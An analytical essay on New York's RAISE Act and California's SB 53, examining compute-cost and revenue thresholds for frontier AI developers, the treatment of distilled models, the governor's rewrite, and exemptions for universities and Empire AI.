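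The cost also depends on numerical precision. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and the H100's maximum speed roughly doubles from 16-bit to 8-bit precision. The act counted an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. At the same utilization and $2 an hour, 10^26 operations at 8-bit precision would cost about $69 million.

As computation gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold covers fewer models trained with a given amount of it. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and the cost per operation halves every two years. In four years, the same run will cost $25 million, and a model will need more than 4 × 10^26 operations to pass $100 million. The bill didn't adjust the threshold for inflation. Inflation would have had the opposite effect, but much more slowly if computing costs kept falling at that pace.

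As computing gets cheaper, a $100 million cost threshold would exempt more models trained with 10^26 operations every year. That is a defect if the threshold is meant to cover dangerous models and models of this size are dangerous, because they don't become safer when the price falls. But if the legislature wanted to spare companies that couldn't afford compliance staff, a threshold that exempts more computing as prices fall is roughly what it needed. The amended act has no cost threshold for models, so someone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations for $25 million in 2030 will be a frontier developer with at least the lower-tier duties.

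The price date adds some luck. Two companies could train identical models, one starting in January and the other in September, and only one might cross the threshold because cloud prices changed in between. But a developer knows the price before it starts training and can estimate the cost from the planned length of the run.

### Distilled models and the $100 million total

In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. The developer might put a million questions to the teacher and train the student to give similar answers. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability at a small fraction of the cost, so a test based only on training compute would not cover the student.

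Under the act's definition of distillation, the developer had to use a supervised learning technique, which means training a model on examples of the desired output. The student had to be smaller than the teacher, with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The teacher had to be a full-scale model, so a model distilled from another distilled model wasn't covered. The definition applied regardless of who owned the teacher, so a company that trained a student on answers from a competitor's model could be covered.

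These conditions were open to dispute. A developer could train its model by reinforcement learning and use the teacher only to grade the results, which isn't obviously supervised learning, or it could make the student the same size as the teacher. It might also be unable to tell whether a competitor's model counted as full-scale, because few companies publish how much compute they use.

The $100 million total mattered only for developers of distilled models. A full-scale model has, by definition, a compute cost above $100 million, so training one puts the developer over the total immediately. A developer that has trained only distilled models has to add up their costs:

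| Models trained | Spending that counts | Large developer? |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, costing $130 million | $130 million | Yes |
| One model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, costing $90 million | None, because it is not a frontier model | No |
| 11 distilled models at $9 million each | $99 million | No |
| 12 distilled models at $9 million each | $108 million | Yes |
| 30 distilled models at $4 million each | None, because each is below $5 million | No |

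Every distilled frontier model costs more than $5 million, so a developer with 20 of them has passed the $100 million total. Very few companies are likely to train that many distilled models without training a full-scale one.

The distillation rule therefore mattered most for companies that were already large developers, which often sell smaller, cheaper versions of their main models. If one had spent $8 million distilling such a version from its full-scale model, that version would also have been a frontier model, and the company would have had to meet the act's safety duties for it before deploying it.

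On DeepSeek's own figures, the act as passed did not cover the company. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research. That is just above the act's floor for a distilled model. V3 used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so it could only have qualified as a distilled model, and New York would have had to show that DeepSeek made it from a full-scale one. DeepSeek would also have had to train 18 models at that cost to spend more than $100 million.

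### How the figures changed in the legislature

The test developed over three published versions of the bill, known as prints. The New York State Senate published the original on 27 March 2025. According to PolicyRisk, another tracking site, an amended "A" print followed on 3 June and the "B" print on 9 June. The legislature passed the B print on 12 June. The comparison below also uses the A print from the New York State Senate.

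| Rule | 27 March | 3 June (A) | 9 June (B, as passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that counts toward cost | Compute used in training the model | Same | Compute used in the final training run |
| Price | Average market price | Average published market price | Same as A |
| Minimum cost of a distilled frontier model | None | None | More than $5 million |
| Minimum cost of the developer's costliest frontier model | More than $5 million | More than $5 million | No separate minimum |
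| Developer's total | More than $100 million | Same | Same |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of total compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | Same as A |
| Yearly report of compute cost to the state | Required | None | None |
| Duties before training, for a developer about to qualify | Yes | Yes | None |

The $100 million figures stayed the same throughout, but the B print changed how the $5 million figure applied. In the two earlier prints, every distilled model was a frontier model regardless of cost, and a developer needed at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million to count as large. A company with one distilled model at $6 million and 95 at $1 million would have been covered, with a total of $101 million. Under the B print, only the $6 million model would have counted toward the total. The change also meant that a company such as OpenAI would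 not have had to prepare a safety protocol for every small distilled model it released.

The original print also based fines on compute costs. The maximum for a first violation was 5% of a developer's total compute costs, which came to $5 million for a developer with $100 million in costs and $100 million for one with $2 billion. The A print replaced the percentages with fixed maximums, which match the original ones for a developer with $200 million in costs. This change raised the maximum fine for developers with lower costs and reduced it for those with higher costs. For a developer with $2 billion in costs, the maximum for a first violation fell by 90%, to $10 million.

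Percentage fines had required the state to know each developer's compute cost, and the original print made large developers report it every year. The reporting duty disappeared when the fines became fixed sums, which would have left New York with no routine way to check whether a company's compute costs had passed $100 million. A company could have calculated for itself that it was just below the threshold, and the Attorney General would have had to demand its training records to prove otherwise. SB 53's revenue test has much the same weakness, though revenue is easier to check.

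The B print also removed the requirement that a company put a basic safety protocol in place before starting a training run large enough to make it a large developer. Under the text as passed, such a company had no duties until it "has trained" a frontier model. The amended act applies from the start of the run.

### Lasting status and transferred models

The $100 million total had no time limit. A developer that spent $60 million on distilled models in one year and $50 million three years later would have passed the threshold, and it would have remained a large developer even if it never trained another model. Under the revenue test, by contrast, a developer's tier can change every January.

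The act as passed had no rule for combining affiliates' spending. But it defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which would probably have let the state combine the spending of a parent company and a subsidiary that trained models under a common plan. Earlier prints went further by requiring courts to disregard corporate structures that companies had set up to limit their liability unreasonably, but the B print dropped that clause.

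If a large developer sold a model with full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the buyer became the large developer. A bank that bought a failed startup's $150 million model on these terms would have taken on the startup's duties without having spent anything on training, and the startup would presumably have been free of them for that model. An ordinary license didn't transfer the status because the developer kept its rights. Publishing a model's weights didn't transfer it either.

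SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no such rule, so if either is read literally, the new owner of a transferred model may have no duties under it.

### Duties for a company without a product

A large developer had to write and follow a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. It had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the Attorney General and the state's emergency services division. It also had to keep its test results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests.

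Companies had 72 hours to report a safety incident, which could be the theft of a model's weights, unauthorized use of a model, a critical failure of the developer's controls, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The incident had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are narrower on this point, especially for stolen weights.

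The meaning of "deploy" was especially important for companies with no revenue. Under the act as passed, a developer deployed a frontier model by using it or making it available to others, unless the purpose was to develop the model or to evaluate it or other frontier models. A lab that kept a finished model secret but had its engineers use it to write software would, on the face of the text, have needed to publish a safety protocol. The amended act doesn't treat such internal use as deployment.

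### The governor's rewrite

New York governors often agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the following session. The legislature passed the RAISE Act six months before delivering it to Hochul, and both sides used that time to try to influence the amendments she would ask for.

Transformer's October 2025 article *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York that year. The group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising since the start of June. Its Google advertisements against the act appeared more than 6 million times.

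Some of the advertisements claimed that the act would harm startups and eliminate thousands of technology jobs in New York. This argument was weak for most startups, because a company had no duties under the act if it built products on other firms' models or trained its own model for $50 million. The spending test could cover a startup only if it had a great deal of money. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a lab thought to be doing large training runs without revenue.

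The trade group Chamber of Progress objected to the whole bill, telling Hochul that it lacked "a clear policy rationale" and any demonstrated urgency. None of the industry arguments that Transformer reported was specifically about measuring spending instead of revenue. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, said that he had sent drafts to the leading AI companies long before introducing the bill, and that some had given substantial comments. He accused California venture capital groups of refusing to discuss the wording and then spending heavily to defeat the bill.

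Hochul's office sent legislators its changes in December. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing people who had read the document, reported that she had replaced the original text with a near copy of SB 53. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* gave the same account. Her changes removed the $100 million compute-cost threshold.

Legislative leaders at first refused a straight copy of California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that they had received the rewrite as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and that a veto looked likely if the governor wouldn't compromise. She had until 19 December to decide.

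She signed the bill that day, after a compromise that started from her text. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists what the legislators recovered, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the requirement to describe safety measures in detail, and a new state office with broader authority than any in California. They did not recover the spending test or the ban on releasing unsafe models. The article doesn't report whether the governor rejected the spending test or the sponsors traded it for something they wanted more.

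### The reasons for matching California

In her approval memorandum, the statement a New York governor may issue when signing a bill, Hochul complained that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In the long passage quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she announced an agreement on published safety frameworks and incident reports but gave no reason for preferring revenue to spending.

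The complaint about specificity fits some parts of the original better than others. "Unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards" are vague terms for a company facing a $10 million fine. The spending test had a definite number, though "average published market prices" and "final training run" left gaps. The revenue test also has gaps, and New York copied California's wording without fixing them.

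A wish for uniform rules explains the change more directly. The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), saying the alignment reduced "patchwork policy" for companies that operate in several states. With a shared definition, a developer can determine its tier once for both states. Under the original plan, it would have needed its revenue for California and the list-price cost of each final training run for New York. That extra work would have been small for a company that spends billions on computing. Uniform rules helped more with drafting frameworks and reports, and New York could have had most of that benefit while keeping its own size test.

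Critics saw the change as a concession to the industry. Berman and Oberfield, both lawyers, write that technology companies pressed their views aggressively and led the governor to soften the bill. The American Prospect reported that Conway, a recent donor to Hochul's campaign, was also backing Leading the Future, a network of political committees that had promised to spend $100 million on the midterm elections. One of its committees had run an attack advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. Those connections show that the bill's opponents had access and money, but they don't establish why the test was dropped. The governor had replaced the bill's entire text, so nobody needed to ask separately for the test to be removed.

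The sponsors still called the result a victory. Bores told City & State that the negotiations had moved the bill beyond SB 53, and his co-sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, said New York had passed the strongest law in the country. They had a reasonable case on incident reporting and state oversight, but New York's size test ended up the same as California's.

City & State reported that the original spending test, unlike the revenue test that replaced it, would have covered the many AI developers that raise millions or billions of dollars from investors while earning little. The article adds that the test would also have covered companies in China and other countries that generally have lower revenue. The spending test would have covered those foreign companies only if they had spent more than $100 million on qualifying models at American prices, and DeepSeek's published figures for V3 show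 how much a company could achieve with less. Using American prices would have kept cheap foreign electricity or subsidized chips from lowering a company's total.

Others would have gained from keeping the original test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's alert, describes the amendment as narrowing the group of developers with additional obligations. This is right for companies with little revenue, but the new test can also reach companies that the old one missed:

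| Developer | Act as passed | Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue; a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $150 million | Large developer, with all the duties | Lower tier |
| No revenue; a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, costing $90 million | Not covered | Lower tier |
| $10 billion in revenue; the same $90 million model | Not covered | Upper tier |
| $300 million in revenue; 12 distilled models at $9 million each | Large developer, with all the duties | Not covered if each used less than 10^26 operations |
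| $10 billion in revenue; a weather model with 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $150 million | Large developer, with all the duties | Presumably not covered |

The cases in the second and third rows will become more common as computation gets cheaper. The first row describes the companies the sponsors most wanted to keep. Under the earlier law, these companies could be fined up to $30 million for a repeated violation. The later law gives them only the lower-tier duties, and its penalty section includes no fine for neglecting those duties.

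The distillation rule was also removed, without a replacement. A distilled model is now a frontier model only if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. A company that copies most of a leading model's abilities for $20 million has no duties under either state's act unless it has also trained a model above the compute threshold.

### Eight days in March 2026

The replacement bill was introduced in the Assembly on 6 January 2026, a day before the new legislative session began, and in the Senate two days later. Hochul signed it on 27 March, when the original act had apparently been in force for eight days.

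The B print was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026, counting from 19 December 2025. In December, Berman and Oberfield had told readers to expect enforcement in the spring. The amending act moved the start date to 1 January 2027, but that change took effect only when Hochul signed it. Its drafters presumably expected her to sign before 19 March, since the text (New York State Senate, 2026) changes the start date as though the original act had not yet taken effect.

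The spending test was formally law from 19 to 26 March. A company that had spent more than $100 million on a frontier model and deployed it that week without a published safety protocol would have broken the act. In New York, repealing a statute generally doesn't cancel penalties already incurred under it, so the Attorney General could in theory still sue over a violation from those eight days. There is no public sign that she has tried. A company would have a sympathetic defense, because the governor had announced three months earlier that the text was about to be replaced.

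## The exemption for colleges and universities

Both versions of the RAISE Act exempt academic research at colleges and universities, but SB 53 doesn't. The text the legislature passed in June 2025 put the exemption in the definition of a large developer, which excluded accredited colleges and universities "to the extent that such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research" (New York State Senate). The amended act moves the exemption to a separate section and limits it to "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" doing academic research on AI models.

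The amendment added the words "in New York state", which remove most of the country's private universities from the exemption. The act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in New York, even in part. The original text would have exempted the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) if it trained a frontier model for research and released it to New Yorkers. Under the amended text, MIT would be a large frontier developer, since its revenue is far above $500 million, and would have to register and publish a safety framework. A university based elsewhere with a campus in Manhattan could argue that it is "in New York state", but the act doesn't say whether a campus is enough.

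### What counts as academic research

Neither text defines "academic research", but the phrase "to the extent" means that the exemption depends on how the university uses its model. If Columbia University trains a frontier model to study how such models store facts, and publishes the results, that is plainly academic research. If Columbia then sells access to a hospital chain, the sale is not academic research, and the university would have to issue a transparency report like any other developer. If its admissions office uses the model to read applications, Columbia would not have to issue a transparency report for that use, because it is not deploying the model to a third party. But it would probably have to register, because the amended act bars a large frontier developer from operating a frontier model in the state without registering, and Columbia's revenue is in the billions.

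It is harder to say whether publishing the model's weights counts as research. Researchers often release weights so that others can check their results, which suggests that it does. But once the weights are public, companies can build products on them, and the risk is the same as if a company had released the weights. A court would probably accept the release as research if it accompanied a scientific paper and the university charged nothing.

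### The Empire AI exemption

The amended act also exempts Empire AI, the state's shared computing project for researchers. Governor Hochul launched it in April 2024, and it had ten member institutions by the time of HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025). The exemption names the project's consortium and its institute. New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) defines the consortium as a not-for-profit corporation and the institute as the state-owned computing center that the consortium manages at the University at Buffalo.

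The Empire AI exemption is not limited to research. If the consortium trained a frontier model and sold it, the RAISE Act would not apply to the sale, although the institute's statute directs it toward responsible research and public-interest uses of AI.

The exemption doesn't mention the consortium's members. Most of them are universities and don't need it, but Central New York Business Journal's *New state budget includes funding for the Empire AI consortium* lists seven founding members, including the Flatiron Institute, a research institute in Manhattan that is not a college. If Flatiron's scientists trained a frontier model on Empire AI's machines, Flatiron would probably be the developer, because its scientists would have designed and run the training and the consortium would only have supplied the machines.

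Under a new state program, a center at Binghamton University will test advanced AI systems with Empire AI's computing power and the help of more than 80 scientists, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The center's work doesn't depend on the exemption, because testing somebody else's model doesn't make the tester a frontier developer.

### Public universities and the definition of "person"

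A frontier developer has to be a "person". Both New York texts define the word with the same list, which includes individuals, partnerships and corporations and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" implies that the earlier items are nongovernmental too. The State University of New York (SUNY) is legally a corporation, but it is also part of the state government, so it presumably isn't a person under the act.

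This gives public universities wider protection than the academic exemption. It is not limited to research, so SUNY could sell a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. It also has no geographic limit, so the University of Michigan is outside the act, while MIT, a private university, is not. The academic exemption therefore matters mainly for private institutions such as Columbia, Cornell and New York University.

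A separate private nonprofit, the Research Foundation for SUNY, administers much of the university's outside research funding, and it isn't an accredited college. If the foundation employed the researchers and signed the contract for the chips, the state could argue that the foundation had trained the model. A court would more likely treat the work as SUNY's, but a university planning a training run of that size would want to settle the point beforehand.

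### Universities under SB 53

SB 53 does not exempt academic research, as Morrison Foerster notes in its comparison of the two laws. Under the act's text, a private university in California with revenue above $500 million that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer. It would have all the upper-tier duties and face the same penalties as a company.

The university would have a weak argument that the legislature had businesses in mind. It could cite the act's findings, which mention "smaller companies" and "industry actors". But California's consumer privacy law, which has a similar revenue test, expressly limits its main duties to organizations run for profit, and SB 53 has no such limit.

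Large private universities exceed $500 million in revenue through tuition, research grants and patient care alone. Whether a smaller college does may depend on whether a court counts the money it draws from its endowment as revenue. A college that receives $350 million a year in tuition and grants and draws $200 million from its investments reaches $550 million only if the draw counts. Universities commonly include the draw in their operating revenue, but the college could argue that it is spending money it already owned.

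SB 53's text, as AGORA reproduces it, doesn't define "person", so the University of California's position is less certain than SUNY's. California courts hesitate to apply general statutory words to public bodies when that would interfere with their governmental powers. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" who could be sued under the state's False Claims Act. The state constitution also gives the University of California considerable independence from the legislature, though general public-safety laws can still bind it. If SB 53 does cover the university, its revenue, which is in the tens of billions of dollars, clearly puts it in the higher tier.

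SB 53 also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. Unlike New York, which exempted Empire AI, California didn't exempt its cluster from the duties in the same act. CalCompute is still a plan, and the consortium designing it is to dissolve once it submits its report.

A New York university that is exempt from the RAISE Act could still have duties under SB 53. The California law isn't expressly limited to developers based in the state, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may reach beyond California's borders. If Columbia offered its model to Californians, it could be a large frontier developer under SB 53 despite its exemption in New York.

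### Company-funded labs, spin-outs and research institutes

Suppose a chip company gives a New York university $150 million to train a frontier model. If professors choose the research question, run the training and can publish what they find, the university has trained the model and the exemption should apply. If the company's engineers run the training on its own machines and two professors help write the paper, the company is the developer, with no exemption. In cases between these two, the state could use the phrase "group of persons acting in concert" to treat the company and the university as a single person, which would not be an accredited college.

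Universities also set up companies to sell what their researchers have made. If such a company takes over a frontier model that the university trained under the exemption, the company's duties depend on the version of the act. Under the transfer rule in the original version, the company would have become the large developer only if the university kept no rights in the model. The rule would rarely have applied, because universities usually license their work instead of selling it and often keep the right to use it in further research.

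The amended act has no transfer rule, so on a literal reading the spin-out could sell the model without publishing a transparency report or reporting incidents. The university might still have obligations if handing over the model counts as deploying it, because a commercial transfer is not obviously research, though it could argue that the transfer was an ordinary way of putting its research to use. The amended act requires a large frontier developer to file a new disclosure statement when a model changes ownership, but an exempt university will never have filed the first one.

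If the spin-out later trains its own frontier model, it becomes a frontier developer, and its tier can depend on who controls it. A company with no revenue would enter the upper tier if Columbia controlled it, because Columbia's revenue would count. If SUNY controlled the same company, it would stay in the lower tier in New York, because an affiliate must also be a "person" and SUNY does not count as one. Universities seldom keep control of their spin-outs, so this probably affects few companies.

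Neither state exempts nonprofit research institutes that are not colleges. An exemption for every nonprofit doing research would have covered OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Accreditation is hard for an AI company to obtain, but it is a crude way to tell one from a university. The result can look arbitrary for an institute like Flatiron, whose scientists publish papers much as professors do.

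The table assumes that each institution uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model for research, spends $150 million on that compute, and releases the model in both states.

| Institution | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private university in New York, $5 billion in revenue | Exempt | Exempt | Upper tier |
| Private university in another state, $5 billion in revenue | Exempt | Upper tier | Upper tier |
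| Public university | Presumably not covered | Presumably not covered | Unclear |
| Private research institute, $100 million in revenue | Large developer | Lower tier | Lower tier |
| Empire AI consortium, revenue below $500 million | Large developer | Exempt | Lower tier |

### How far universities are from 10^26 operations

Universities appear to be well short of the compute threshold. Stanford's Marlowe cluster opened with 248 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster would need about 32 years of running nothing else to perform 10^26 operations.

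The largest academic projects use national supercomputers. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training it took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or a sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold. The supercomputer they used has more than 10,000 chips comparable to the H100. They could have passed the threshold in about nine months if they had used the entire machine for one model, but hundreds of other research groups also depend on it.

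Money is also an obstacle. Engadget puts Empire AI's total funding at $500 million. By the earlier estimates, training one model with 10^26 operations would cost $83 million to $139 million, or about 17% to 28% of that total. The funding also has to pay for a building, staff and years of shared use.

The exemption therefore probably has little effect on anyone's duties today. It could matter sooner if a court held that fine-tuning another developer's frontier model makes a lab a frontier developer, because the two acts would then cover much ordinary academic work. Private universities in New York could rely on the exemption in that case, but Stanford could not.

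The exemption's scope will also matter more as computation gets cheaper. If the cost of an operation halved every two years, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in six years, which a large research grant could cover. Because the amended act has no cost threshold, private universities outside New York that did such a run would have to comply.

### The AI Alliance's campaign

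Some universities belonged to the AI Alliance, which campaigned against the RAISE Act even though the act exempted the universities' research. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reported for The Verge that the group had probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements against the bill. Other industry groups spent much more. The advertisements began on 23 November 2025 and may have reached more than two million people, according to the advertising library of Meta, which is also a member of the group. They claimed that the act would slow an industry with 400,000 high-tech jobs in New York. The passages Field quotes don't mention universities.

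The Alliance's members included IBM, Intel and other technology companies, along with New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon and Notre Dame. Field asked the universities whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, but it had not commented by the time she published. Membership alone doesn't show that a university approved or had even seen the advertisements.

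In arguing against the bill on its campaign page, the AI Alliance objected that the exemption "does not address safety concerns that academic-produced models might pose". The objection is fair, since a dangerous model is no safer when a university trains it, but it mattered little in practice in 2025, when no university was known to be near the threshold.

The Alliance also predicted that company laboratories might leave the state or stop working with New York's universities, because the act would regulate the companies but not their academic partners. Leaving would have done little to help a company that still wanted New York customers, since the act applied to any frontier model deployed there. Ending a collaboration would not have removed a company's duties for its own models either. The campaign page also made the bill sound broader than it was, because it described the bill as covering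 developers that spent more than $5 million on a frontier or distilled model. A footnote gave the $100 million cost threshold for a full-scale model, but the page omitted the separate requirement that the developer had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

The rewrite that followed kept the exemption for Alliance members New York University and Cornell, and added one for Empire AI, a consortium they both helped found. It removed the exemption for Dartmouth and Notre Dame, Alliance members that are private and based in other states.

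## Why lawmakers added developer size to a compute threshold

New York explicitly exempted universities. For small companies, both states rely on a revenue test. New York copied its current test from SB 53, so the reasons for using revenue come mostly from California. SB 53 had no size test until mid-July 2025, when a committee added one set at $100 million and explained why. Seven weeks later the threshold was $500 million, and no public document explains that number.

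### A revenue test at $100 million

When the California Senate passed SB 53 in the spring of 2025, the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 8 July, Wiener added requirements for safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports. These applied to any person who had trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's size.

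SB 53's compute threshold was itself intended as a test of developer size. One of the bill's findings was that 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote with its allies that SB 53 would put no burden on smaller companies. The Attorney General could adjust which developers the bill covered, but only among "well-resourced large developers". If poorer developers posed a catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to ask the Legislature for a new law.

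On 16 July, with Wiener's agreement, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a second condition, that a developer's annual gross revenues exceed $100 million in the preceding calendar year. The committee wanted to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". It also considered compute alone an imperfect way to decide whom to regulate, and quoted the California report on frontier AI, which had concluded that compute thresholds "may function best when used as an initial filter". For the $100 million figure, it cited a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published on 7 July.

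Anthropic had given two examples of a size threshold, annual revenue of about $100 million or annual spending of about $1 billion on research and development or capital. The committee adopted the revenue threshold but not the spending one, and did not explain why. A lab with no revenue that spent $2 billion a year on research would have met Anthropic's spending threshold but not the committee's test.

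The committee also appears to have deleted the finding about highly resourced developers, since each finding after it moved up a letter. The deletion makes sense because if the threshold of 10^26 operations covered only rich companies, lawmakers would not need a size threshold to protect startups.

The committee's appeal to the California report is less convincing. A first filter needs a second stage that examines whatever gets through, and the obvious choice is a test of what the model can do, whereas revenue measures the company. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in the report that they "caution against the use of customary developer-level metrics". The committee therefore answered their criticism of compute with a kind of measure they liked less. It didn't give the obvious reply that its size test would apply only after the compute test.

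The same amendments raised compliance costs by requiring yearly independent audits from 2030 and making developers publish the thresholds at which they would treat a model as dangerous. An exemption for small companies made sense alongside these new requirements.

### The rise to $500 million

The 5 September text raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, created the lower tier and counted affiliates' revenue. The July amendments had counted only the developer's own revenue, so a large company could have avoided the bill's requirements by training its models in a subsidiary with little revenue.

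The table shows what each version required of a developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had no affiliates.

| Developer's revenue | 8 July text | 16 July amendments | 5 September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | None | Lower-tier duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Lower-tier duties |
| $2 billion | All duties | All duties | All duties |

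The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The bill did become narrower for a developer with $300 million, but for one with $50 million, the September text was stricter than the version the committee approved in July. It restored incident reports, whistleblower rules and a short transparency report.

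The committee wrote that two tiers allowed the bill to put stricter duties on "the better-resourced large frontier developers" while keeping a baseline for everyone else. It did not explain the dollar threshold, and its reasoning for having two tiers would support $100 million or $1 billion equally well.

The duties became lighter as the revenue threshold rose from $100 million, so concern about cost doesn't explain the increase either. The September text dropped the audits, required less detail in the safety framework, and let developers send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments instead of publishing the assessments. A company with $150 million in revenue that could manage the July duties could presumably manage the September ones. Perhaps the negotiators decided that $100 million had been too low from the start, but if so, nobody recorded that reason.

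The record does not show who asked for the $500 million revenue threshold. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, attributed the late changes to discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. In an interview on 17 September, Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details.

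The opponents whose letters the committee printed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups (TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association), wrote in both July and September that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size". A higher revenue threshold moved the bill further from that position. The trade groups' members include some of the largest technology companies, which gain nothing from an exemption for smaller rivals. In July the groups had warned the Legislature to "avoid granting competitive advantages" where companies disagreed.

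Chamber of Progress came closer to asking for relief for small companies. In July it complained about the administrative burden on startups, but it wanted a test based on a model's capabilities and uses. It also criticized a compute-cost threshold of $100 million that was not in the 8 July text, so at least part of its letter was probably about an earlier version of the bill. Anthropic, the only developer the committee named as a supporter, had suggested $100 million.

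These letters may not capture everyone's final position. The committee noted on 11 September that some groups might not have had time to respond to amendments printed late the previous week. The Legislature settled on $500 million eight days after those amendments appeared. The committee approved the bill on 11 September by 12 votes to 1, the Assembly passed it by 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025).

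### Stated and unstated reasons

The table separates what participants gave as reasons from what an outsider can only infer.

| Reason for the size test | Status |
|---|---|
| To spare smaller startups | Stated by the committee in July |
| To correct for the weaknesses of compute as a measure | Stated by the committee in July |
| To put stricter duties on developers with more resources | Stated by the committee in September |
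| To meet opponents' concerns | Stated by the committee for the increase to $500 million, without naming an opponent who had asked for it |
| Smaller companies are less likely to build powerful models | Stated by Anthropic in its letter of support |
| To answer the startup argument used against SB 1047 | Inferred |
| To improve the chances of the governor's signature | Inferred |
| To limit the state's own workload | Inferred |
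| To prepare for cheaper training | Inferred |

The debate over SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, probably influenced this decision a good deal. In 2024, venture capital investors and other opponents argued that the bill would burden startups, although it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A revenue threshold addresses that objection more directly than a training-cost threshold, because a startup can immediately see that its revenue is below the limit.

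Newsom's veto of SB 1047 complicates the second inference. He had objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A revenue test does not address that objection and arguably makes the problem worse, as the Chamber of Commerce and its allies pointed out. If the size test helped win Newsom's signature, it did so by reducing opposition, not by answering his objection. His office took part in the discussions that preceded the September text, but there is no public account of what it asked for.

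The state's workload is a smaller consideration. An Assembly floor analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an estimate that the Office of Emergency Services might need low millions of dollars a year, depending on staffing, to handle risk summaries and incident reports. With fewer companies in the upper tier, the office would have fewer summaries to read. Nobody gave this as a reason for the higher threshold, and the saving would be modest because the largest developers will send most of the material.

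Nobody in the Legislature set out a full argument for adding a size test to a compute test. It seems to need four premises:

1. Training compute describes a model and doesn't show whether its developer has the means to comply.
2. The duties cost enough to burden a small company.
3. As training gets cheaper, a fixed line of 10^26 operations will catch more developers, and smaller ones.
4. The serious risks lie with well-resourced developers, so sparing the others loses little.

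### Whether compute already shows who can pay

In 2025, the difference between compute and money had little practical importance, because a company that could raise roughly $100 million for one training run of 10^26 operations could normally also pay for a lawyer and a few safety specialists. Wiener's deleted finding rested on the same point.

The best argument for considering developer size is that money spent on compute is no longer available for compliance. Suppose a startup raises $150 million and spends $120 million on a single training run, leaving $30 million for salaries, offices and everything else. If complying with the upper-tier duties costs $3 million a year, that is 2.5% of the cost of the run but 10% of the remaining money. A company may also have got its computing without paying cash, since cloud companies sometimes invest in AI startups by giving them computing time. In that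 case, its compute total is a poor measure of how much cash it has.

This supports adding some measure of the developer's financial resources. It doesn't show that revenue is the right measure, since most new AI companies pay for both chips and lawyers with investors' money.

### What the duties cost

The Legislature adopted the exemption without an official estimate of the cost it was meant to relieve. The floor analysis has seven entries on costs to California's agencies, courts and university system, but none on costs to developers. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote of "substantial compliance costs" but gave no figure in the passages the committee printed. The Secure AI Project and its allies, who also gave no figure, considered the requirements minimal compared with what large developers were already doing voluntarily.

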